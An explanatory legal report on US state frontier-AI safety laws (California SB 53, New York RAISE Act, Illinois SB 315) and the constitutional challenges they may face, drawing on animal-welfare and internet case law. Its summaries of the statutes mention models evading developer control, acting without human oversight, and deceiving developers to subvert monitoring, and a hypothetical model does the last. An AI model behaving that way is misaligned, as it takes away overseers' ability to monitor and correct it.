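# Whether US states can constitutionally regulate the safety practices of frontier AI developers

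## What do the state laws on frontier AI require, and what in the Constitution could limit them?

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, able to write software, work through scientific problems and hold a conversation. A small number of companies train them, using vast amounts of computing power. Since September 2025, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws on how those companies handle the gravest risks from their models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Congress has enacted no comparable law. Whether the states may act in its place is a constitutional question because the companies sell much the same product everywhere, so one state's law can change what a company does in another.

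Opponents argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, that federal law or policy displaces them, or that they force companies to speak. The strength of each argument depends on what the statutes require, which is less than readers might expect from such a heated debate.

### The three statutes

California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces key elements of the act to a report by a California expert working group and gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

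New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). An amending bill, S.8828, replaced the act's operative text before the original took effect. The new version, published by the New York State Senate, repeats long passages of the California act word for word. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois law, published by the General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, borrows from both the California and New York acts.

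Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state-specific rules. The choice of word matters in court because "patchwork" suggests a burden on commerce. "Template" better describes the laws' definitions and main duties, though "patchwork" partly fits their deadlines, filings and audits.

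All three laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a short report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each statute applies only to large developers, so a smaller firm would face little penalty for ignoring these duties.

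These statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statutes do not cover bias, defamation, job losses or ordinary consumer harm.

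The central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. Each state's law lists the same ten topics, in the same order, that the framework must address. They include how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft, and how it manages models that it uses only internally. The statutes leave the content of the framework to the company, which may set its danger thresholds high or low, and no provision lets a state official block a model because it is unsafe. Because the company must comply with the framework it publishes, breaking it is a violation that can cost a million dollars. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since the developer must describe "in detail"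 how it "handles" each topic, while the California and Illinois laws require it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website address, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly release with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the reason and keep the full version for five years. The California and New York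 legislatures both found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. Defenders of the laws can cite this finding as evidence that the burden is light, but it also gives challengers a reason to question what compelling publication adds.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, and each state exempts those reports from its public records law. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers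 must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and in New York and Illinois the state office has a say in that schedule.

New York and Illinois go further than California by putting a condition on doing business, in addition to duties to publish and report. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, with its ownership and contact details, and paid its share of the cost of running the law. This is not a license in the usual sense, because neither law expressly lets the state refuse a complete filing on safety grounds.

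Only Illinois requires an audit. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party, with no financial interest in the developer, to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The developer may not tie payment to the result and must give the auditor access to unredacted documents. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the statute and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, but does not certify that the model is safe.

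The table sets the provisions side by side.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Link to the state | None in the text | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No general clause; the filing duty applies to developing, deploying or operating at least partly in Illinois |
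| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, with handling described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
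| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing and fees | None | Statement renewed every two years; share of state costs | Statement renewed every year; share of state costs |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failure to file | Same as New York |
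| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for filings | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for filings |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |

The row on links to the state will matter most for the objection that these laws regulate conduct elsewhere. New York's law has a scope clause and California's SB 53 does not, so on its face SB 53 applies to any company in the world that meets its definitions. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" when they do academic research on AI. Limiting this exemption to one state's institutions is odd, and a challenger looking for favoritism toward locals would start there.

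Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of the Illinois duties, including the audit, start a year after the rest. Through 2027, Illinois will therefore require a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but will not yet require it to have a framework. This should not matter in practice, because California already requires one and New York will from January 2027.

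More states may enact frontier AI laws. Legislators in Massachusetts and Michigan have introduced bills, but neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third state to do so in July 2026. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

### Models below the threshold

In December 2026, it became doubtful that a threshold of 10^26 operations would catch the most capable models and spare everyone else, as it had once seemed to. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported.

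Companies can count training compute in more than one way, so it matters whether Anthropic's count matches the legal one. In nearly identical words, the three statutes count the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage in which a model improves by trial and reward.) *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification on social media that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. If the figure had left out these later stages, adding them might have pushed many Claude models over the legal threshold. If the clarification is right, most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, are not "frontier models"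 under any of the three laws.

Anthropic might still be covered by the laws, because under the California and New York definitions one qualifying model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations, which is a plausible guess from an outsider. However, the duties mostly apply model by model. Suppose a company trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations, and then trained a better model, B, from scratch with 6 × 10^25. The company is a frontier developer because of A, but its framework has to cover only A. It can release B without a transparency report, and if B deceives its developers in the way the fourth kind of incident describes, no one has to report it to the state. Under the California and Illinois acts, reporting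 incidents with models below the threshold is expressly encouraged "but not required".

Whether B exceeds the threshold can depend on how the company made it, so two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides. If the company made B by fine-tuning A, the count for B includes A's original training run, and B is over the threshold before the fine-tuning begins. If the company trained B from scratch on text that A had generated, there is no clear basis for adding A's compute, because the definition lists training runs and modifications but does not mention the production of training data. A regulator could argue for a wider reading, but that argument is harder to make when the statute imposes penalties.

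The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 avoids the problem because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", not only a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer who warns of danger from model B is therefore protected in California. The Illinois definition refers to frontier models throughout.

California's drafters expected the compute threshold to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to frontier models. It must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold lets companies tell in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify whether the law covers a company, as the surprise at Anthropic's disclosure shows. The department can only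 make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold. Corresponding reports are due starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The low count both hurts and helps the state's case when a court weighs a law's benefits against its burdens. A law that misses many of the best models does less for public safety, but it also burdens companies less.

### The constitutional law in outline

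States can pass safety laws without a grant of power from the US Constitution because they have the police power, a general authority to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare. The Tenth Amendment leaves that authority with the states except where the Constitution takes it away. A challenger therefore has to identify something in federal law that forbids what the state did, and cannot win just by showing that AI safety is a national problem.

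The limit is often the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, which makes the Constitution and valid federal laws superior to state law. When a valid federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. Express preemption applies when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Conflict preemption applies, even without such wording, when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room even for state rules that agree with it. All three kinds require a valid federal law. SB 53 includes a clause that makes the act inapplicable wherever federal law preempts it.

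The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that this power also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. The doctrine mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state ones. Challengers also invoke it against laws that control conduct wholly outside the state (extraterritoriality) or whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds their local benefits (Pike balancing).

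The First Amendment, which binds the states through the Fourteenth, bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. It protects companies as well as people, and it restricts both censorship and compelled speech, which is speech the government forces someone to make. Courts generally review a requirement to state plain facts about a product less strictly than a requirement to voice an opinion on a disputed subject. A release date is clearly a plain fact, but a company's account of how it "approaches" the risk of mass death is harder to classify. A confidential incident report to a state office also raises different questions from a statement on the company's own website.

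A company's chances in court may depend partly on whether it challenges a law in general (a facial challenge) or only the law's use against a particular party (an as-applied challenge). Facial challenges are hard to win. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid. In speech cases, the challenger need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court required lower courts to work through a law's whole range of applications before making that comparison. For SB 53, that range runs from a contact address to a summary of bioweapons tests. Each of the three statutes is also severable, so a court can strike down one provision and leave the others in force. A company could defeat the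 Illinois audit requirement, for example, and still have to file incident reports.

Companies that challenge a new regulation usually ask immediately for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the law while the case proceeds. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), they must show that they are likely to win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The judge is predicting the outcome from an early record. An injunction can block a law for years without settling whether the law is constitutional, and an appeals court may disagree with the judge.

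### No challenge yet

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have heard a constitutional challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. In the best-known recent case about frontier AI, described in AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026), the plaintiffs seek to restrain the developers rather than free them from a state statute. Any claim about how the three laws would fare is therefore a prediction that has to rely on decisions about other state laws.

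Timing partly explains the lack of legal challenges. Only SB 53 is in force, and the largest developers were already publishing much of what it requires. A company can sue before a law takes effect if it faces a credible threat of enforcement, but challengers will be in a stronger position on January 1, 2027. New York and Illinois will then begin to require a filing and a payment from every large developer that operates a frontier model there, with penalties of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to comply.

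## What did courts decide about state animal welfare laws that reach out-of-state farms?

California and Massachusetts ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small crates, wherever the farm is. Most of the farms are in other states, so pork producers have sued, arguing that a state may not use access to its market to change farming elsewhere. Opponents of the frontier AI laws make a similar complaint, and the pork cases are the best guide to how judges now answer it. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let California's ban stand. The justices wrote five separate opinions and agreed on less than the result suggests.

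### Three ways to lose under the dormant commerce clause

Courts are most likely to strike down a state law if it discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Judges may find discrimination in a law's wording, purpose or effects. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which prepares legal analysis for Congress, explains that courts will generally strike down a clearly discriminatory law unless the state proves that the law is "narrowly tailored to advance a legitimate local purpose" and that no reasonable, nondiscriminatory alternative exists. States rarely prove both, but Maine did in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), because the live baitfish it kept out could carry parasites into its waters.

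The extraterritoriality objection grew mostly out of cases about prices. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York had set a minimum price for milk and banned the resale of milk that dealers had bought for less in other states. The ban wiped out the advantage of Vermont farmers, who could produce milk more cheaply than New York farmers. The Supreme Court struck down the ban.

Connecticut required out-of-state beer shippers to swear that their Connecticut prices were, at the time, no higher than their prices in the three neighboring states. A brewer considering a discount in Massachusetts therefore had to consider how it would affect its Connecticut price. In *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law had the practical effect of controlling commerce wholly outside Connecticut, and that it discriminated against brewers and shippers engaged in interstate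 commerce because it applied only to them.

*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned corporate takeovers, not prices. Illinois required anyone making a takeover offer for a company with certain ties to the state to register the offer and wait 20 days, during which a state official could block it. The law could stop a sale of shares even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. A plurality (the largest group of justices who agree on a reason, but fewer than half the Court) thought the law's direct regulation of transactions outside the state was enough to invalidate it. The plurality also worried that if other states passed similar laws, together they would stifle takeovers nationwide. A majority struck the law down on a different ground: its burdens outweighed its benefits.

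That weighing test takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them at its sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them before they left the state, so that buyers would know the fruit came from Arizona. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant it did not need, for about $200,000. The Court wrote that when a state regulates evenhandedly for a legitimate local purpose, and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, its law survives unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the importance of the local interest, and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on interstate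 trade.

Arizona lost because it had only a slight interest in using the company's good name to help other growers. The type of burden weighed against the state even more than the cost, because the Court is especially suspicious of states that require businesses to do work locally when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere. But the Court distinguished Arizona's order from safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation.

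### Proposition 12

California voters approved Proposition 12 in November 2018 with about 63 percent of the vote. The part at issue in *Ross* bans the sale in California of whole pork from a breeding pig, or its immediate offspring, if the farmer kept the breeding pig in a space too small for it to lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs or turn around freely. The measure also requires at least 24 square feet of usable floor space per pig. An Iowa farmer who does not meet these standards may still sell the pork anywhere except California.

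The pork producers said that in practice they could not ignore California's law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023, reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center) that California accounts for 13 percent of the consumer pork market. The state raises few pigs and imports almost all the pork it eats, so the costs would at first fall mostly on companies elsewhere. The producers estimated that farmers would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million to rebuild their housing and make up for lost productivity, and that the cost of raising a pig would rise by more than $13, or 9.2 percent. Processors cut up each pig and send the pieces to buyers in different states, so a farmer might have to follow California's housing rules for a pig even if only part of its meat was sold there.

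The producers also made admissions that weakened their case. They said that 28 percent of the industry had already moved to some form of group housing for pregnant pigs, though not all of it would meet California's standard. They acknowledged that producers could pass at least some of the added cost on to consumers. They also conceded that Proposition 12 puts the same burdens on California's pig farmers as on everyone else. They therefore gave up a discrimination claim, the strongest argument the dormant commerce clause offers, and had to rely on extraterritoriality and Pike balancing.

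A trial judge had dismissed the case before anyone gathered evidence, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court therefore had to assume that the producers' factual claims were true and decide whether they would amount to a constitutional violation.

### Why the Court rejected a rule against effects in other states

The producers argued that a law with the "practical effect of controlling commerce outside the State" should be "almost per se" invalid. Under that rule, a court would strike down nearly every such law without weighing its benefits or asking whether the state had favored its own businesses. All nine justices rejected the rule.

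Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the Court, gave two main reasons. First, the producers had misread the older cases. In the disputes over milk, liquor and beer prices, he wrote, each state had tied its prices to prices elsewhere to deprive out-of-state businesses of a competitive advantage, and the broad language about practical effects referred to that specific practice. Second, the rule they proposed would invalidate far too many state laws. State income taxes lead people and companies to move, environmental laws influence where companies build factories, and libel and securities laws change what people do in other states. Since the founding, states have also passed inspection and health laws with considerable effects beyond their borders.

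Gorsuch's reading of the precedents is the weaker of these reasons. In *Healy*, the Court struck down Connecticut's law for controlling commerce outside the state and gave discrimination as a second ground, so *Ross* narrowed the older case more than Gorsuch acknowledged. He could, however, cite four federal appeals courts that had already limited the price cases in this way. His argument that the producers' rule would condemn too many state laws does not depend on how one reads *Healy*, and the producers had no good answer to it.

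The Court still recognized limits on a state's power to regulate conduct outside its borders. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished the Illinois takeover law in *Edgar*, which directly regulated transactions outside the state between people with no connection to it. Proposition 12 covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. This distinction could matter for California's SB 53, whose text is not limited to in-state sales. Gorsuch also noted that a state may not prosecute another state's citizen for acts committed elsewhere that neither caused nor were intended to cause harm within its borders.

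### Why the producers lost on Pike balancing

For the producers' case to proceed under *Pike*, five justices had to accept both that judges can weigh the burdens of a law like Proposition 12 against its benefits and that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The justices divided as follows.

| Issue in *Ross* | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state law "almost per se" invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
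| Can judges weigh the burdens and benefits of a law like Proposition 12? | Six: Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Three: Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Five: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Four: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Should the producers' Pike claim continue? | Four: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Five: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

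A majority of justices in *Ross* thought the law's burden was substantial, and a majority thought judges could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. The producers still lost because only four justices accepted both propositions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial but that no judge could weigh it against the benefits of this law. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could do the weighing but saw no substantial burden. Legal theorists call this kind of result a doctrinal paradox. It makes *Ross* awkward to apply, since a challenger can truthfully say that most of the Court agreed with each half of the producers' argument.

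Gorsuch argued that courts have no neutral legal rule for comparing farmers' costs with voters' moral objection to cruelty. He quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia likened such balancing to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy." Chief Justice John Roberts replied that courts regularly weigh unlike things against each other, such as free speech and clean streets, or the state's interest in a surgical search and a suspect's privacy.

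Barrett's vote was narrower than Gorsuch's opinion. She accepted the *Pike* test and objected only that courts can't weigh this kind of moral judgment against economic costs. She might therefore be willing to apply the test to a law with more measurable benefits. The benefits of a law meant to prevent deaths or property damage are easier to measure than those of a law meant to keep cruelly produced pork out of shops, though the chance of a catastrophe is also hard to quantify.

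The justices disagreed about the burden because they disagreed about what counts as harm to interstate commerce. Gorsuch, writing for four justices on this point, relied on *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court upheld a Maryland law barring oil producers from running gas stations in the state. The law hurt some out-of-state companies, but other out-of-state companies could take over their business. Gorsuch wrote that, similarly, if some pig farmers won't comply with Proposition 12, others may sell to Californians instead. He argued that the dormant commerce clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their preferred methods.

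Roberts thought the producers had alleged much more than that. Exxon wanted to keep operating in Maryland, whereas the pork producers said that Proposition 12 would force even farmers who did not want to sell in California to comply, because the industry is so interconnected. They also predicted that group housing would spread disease among pigs. Roberts noted that a majority in *Edgar* had counted the "nationwide reach" of the Illinois law as a burden under *Pike*, although only a plurality thought that reach was enough by itself to invalidate the law. On this view, courts still weigh a law's effects in other states against its local benefits, but those effects do not automatically invalidate it.

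Gorsuch had two strong replies to Roberts. First, many states ban the sale of horsemeat, which also harms the interstate market for it, yet hardly anyone thinks the Constitution requires states to allow those sales. Second, if the burden is substantial because California's market is too lucrative to leave, voters in large states have less power than voters in small states to regulate what shops sell. But Gorsuch did not win a majority on this point, because Barrett agreed with Roberts that the producers had described a substantial burden.

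The justices themselves disagreed about how lower courts should read the decision. Kavanaugh considered Gorsuch's discussion of the burden controlling, because four of the five justices in the majority had joined it. He concluded that a better-pleaded challenge, even one to Proposition 12 itself, could succeed or at least survive a motion to dismiss. Gorsuch answered that the judgment depended equally on both rationales. He also stressed five justices' agreement that judges use Pike balancing mainly to expose hidden discrimination or to protect trucks, trains and other means of interstate transportation, and that the pork case fell well outside both categories.

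Gorsuch advised the producers to ask Congress for a national rule, which they had already been trying to get. He cited four failed bills introduced between 2015 and 2019.

### Kavanaugh's other clauses

Justice Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion that no other justice joined, also suggested that challengers had been relying on the wrong part of the Constitution. He warned that other states could copy Proposition 12's approach, each using its market to force its morals on the others. A state might ban fruit picked by immigrants who are in the country unlawfully, goods made by workers earning less than $20 an hour, or products from companies that do, or do not, pay for their employees' abortions.

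He named three clauses that such laws might violate. The Import-Export Clause forbids states to tax imports without Congress's consent. Since 1869, the Court has applied it only to goods from foreign countries, but Justices Scalia and Clarence Thomas had argued that it also covers goods from other states. The Privileges and Immunities Clause entitles citizens of each state to the privileges that other states give their own citizens. The Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to respect other states' public acts, and the producers said that Ohio law expressly allowed farmers to do what Proposition 12 penalizes.

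Kavanaugh did not say whether any of these arguments would succeed. The one based on imports would require the Court to abandon a precedent more than 150 years old and treat a rule about pig housing as a tax. The argument from Ohio law also has a gap, because a state can allow a farming method without giving its farmers a right to sell the products everywhere. California had not punished anyone for how they farmed in Ohio.

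### The challenges after *Ross*

Challengers tried Kavanaugh's suggestions in Massachusetts, where voters had approved a similar law in 2016. Pig farmers from eleven other states and Triumph Foods, a processor the farmers co-own, sued in July 2023, less than three months after *Ross*, and made ten claims.

In *Triumph Foods v. Campbell* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts held that an exemption in the state's animal confinement law discriminated against out-of-state farmers. The court struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the law. The exemption covered sales at federally inspected slaughterhouses. Because the law treats a sale as taking place where the buyer takes physical possession, only a slaughterhouse inside Massachusetts could make much use of it. Neither side appealed the ruling on the exemption, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *Federal Appellate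 Court Upholds Massachusetts Question 3 Animal Confinement Law*.

The farmers and Triumph did appeal their other losses, and in October 2025 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, ruled against them on every one. According to Justia's *Agriculture Law Opinion Summaries*, the court held that the remaining law did not discriminate in purpose or effect and did not impose a substantial burden under *Pike*. The court also rejected a due process claim and claims under each of the three clauses that Kavanaugh had named. This is only one appeals court, but its decision suggests that a challenge that fails under the dormant commerce clause will not easily succeed under those three clauses.

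By the time Triumph Foods and its co-plaintiffs filed their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), they were mainly arguing that federal law preempted the Massachusetts act. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as The New Lede reported that summer in *Supreme Court denies pork industry appeal of animal welfare law* (2026).

The Iowa Pork Producers Association lost its own constitutional challenge to California's Proposition 12 in 2024 in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, according to Hanrahan's *SCOTUS Rejects Prop 12 Case, Seeks Government View on Roundup*. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 30, 2025, according to DTN's *Trump DOJ Targets California Egg Laws* (2025). A refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices agree with the decision below. Still, the Court has now passed up two chances to clear up the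 confusion it created in *Ross*.

Triumph then sued California too. In March 2026 a federal district court dismissed the suit, including the claim that federal meat inspection law preempts Proposition 12, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Rob Bonta et al* (2026).

### Federal statutes as the alternative weapon

The challengers had reason to turn to federal meat law because an earlier challenge to California rules under that law had succeeded. After an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows too sick to stand, the state ordered slaughterhouses to euthanize any animal that could not walk, and forbade them to process it or sell its meat. Federal rules were more permissive, especially for pigs. Because a pig that could not walk might only be tired, inspectors could let the slaughterhouse process it if it proved healthy.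 In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Federal Meat Inspection Act preempted California's rules.

The Court based its decision on express preemption. In the act, Congress had barred states from adding to or departing from federal requirements for the premises, facilities and operations of inspected slaughterhouses. California argued that this clause did not cover its ban on selling the meat, because the ban concerned sales. The Court disagreed because California's reading would let a state impose any rule it wanted on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

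Triumph tried to use the same reasoning against Massachusetts, which also enforces its standard through a ban on sales. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office told the Supreme Court that Triumph had misread *National Meat*, and the state's argument was stronger. California's law governed how workers handled pigs at the slaughterhouse, while the Massachusetts law governs how farmers housed them long before slaughter. A slaughterhouse can still process any healthy pig and sell the meat in another state. The First Circuit found that neither the federal meat inspection act nor a separate federal law on livestock markets preempted the Massachusetts law.

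California's ban on foie gras, the fattened liver of a duck or goose, has faced both kinds of challenge. The state prohibits the sale of products made by force-feeding a bird to enlarge its liver. Producers from Quebec and New York sued when the ban took effect in 2012. In *Association des Éleveurs de Canards et d'Oies du Québec v. Harris* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the ban, finding that it neither discriminated against other states nor improperly controlled farming there.

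The producers then argued that California's foie gras ban was preempted by the Poultry Products Inspection Act, which bars states from setting "ingredient requirements" different from the federal ones. A district judge agreed in 2015 and blocked the ban. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2017, reasoning that ingredients are the physical components of a product, not the way the bird was fed. In 2022 it rejected further preemption and commerce clause arguments. Californians can still buy foie gras by mail, because a district court ruled in 2020 that the ban does not cover sales completed outside the state. This limit also makes the law harder to challenge as extraterritorial.

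In the latest challenge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) sued California in July 2025 over its rules against selling eggs from hens kept in small cages. The department argued that the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970 expressly preempts state requirements "in addition to" or "different from" the federal ones. It also blamed California for raising the price of eggs.

Judge Mark Scarsi of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit, *United States of America v. The State of California* (2026), on March 18, 2026. He ruled that the government lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The mere existence of a state law that federal law might preempt was not such an injury. Agri-Pulse's *Judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit challenging California layer welfare laws* quotes his reasoning that the government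 could otherwise sue to bring state laws "in line with its own political agenda." The ruling does not bind other judges, but if they agree with it, standing would also be an obstacle to a federal lawsuit against a state AI law. It would not stop a lawsuit by a company that the law actually burdened.

Law Commentary's *Federal Court Dismisses U.S. Lawsuit Challenging California Egg Laws* notes that Scarsi did not decide whether federal law preempts the egg rules and gave the government 14 days to amend its complaint. No later ruling on preemption is known. The government would have a hard time on the merits in California because the Ninth Circuit's foie gras decision distinguishes what is in a food from how farmers treated the animal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*, defenders of California's rules pointed out that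 President Trump's own Solicitor General had argued in 2018 against the claim that the egg act preempts them. The Justice Department has a similar suit against Michigan.

Most preemption and commerce clause challenges to these laws have failed. States suffered two lasting defeats, one on each ground, which is too few to show that federal statutes defeat these laws more often than the commerce clause does. Because of the federal meat inspection act, California could no longer apply its stricter rules to pigs in federally inspected slaughterhouses. Massachusetts lost its slaughterhouse exemption under the dormant commerce clause, which made its ban stricter. No court in these cases finally struck down a law that treated local and out-of-state farmers alike merely because it burdened interstate commerce.

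## How have state privacy and internet laws fared?

In the late 1990s, judges struck down several state laws on online content, partly because they believed that someone who published a web page, unlike a pork producer, could not choose which states it reached. Most websites can now tell roughly where their visitors are, and state privacy laws have generally survived under these conditions. But an AI developer differs somewhat from a website because it trains one model and usually writes one safety framework for everyone.

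### Why early courts put the internet beyond state control

Early writers about the internet thought local regulation of it was hopeless. *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Sykes, 2001) summarizes, then disputes, their argument that publishers could send material cheaply into every territory, governments could not stop it at the border, and a publisher under pressure could move somewhere more permissive. Loretta Preska, a federal trial judge in New York, had already based a constitutional ruling on a similar view in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997).

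New York had made it a felony, punishable by one to four years in prison, to send a minor sexual images "harmful to minors" by computer. Library associations, booksellers, internet providers and civil liberties groups sued. Judge Preska compared the internet to a highway or railroad, which let her draw on older cases about interstate transport.

The state argued that its act covered only communications within New York, but Preska found no such limit in the text. She added that no internet communication was purely local. Internet addresses did not reliably show location, people who published web pages could not keep New Yorkers from viewing them, and even an e-mail between two New Yorkers might pass through other states.

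Preska then held that the act regulated conduct wholly outside New York, relying on *Edgar* and *Healy*, the takeover and beer-price cases. The artist Rudolf Kinsky had testified that he removed images from his online studio because he feared prosecution. Preska reasoned that even if he lived in California and wanted to show his work to a buyer in Oregon, he would risk breaking New York law because New Yorkers could open the same page.

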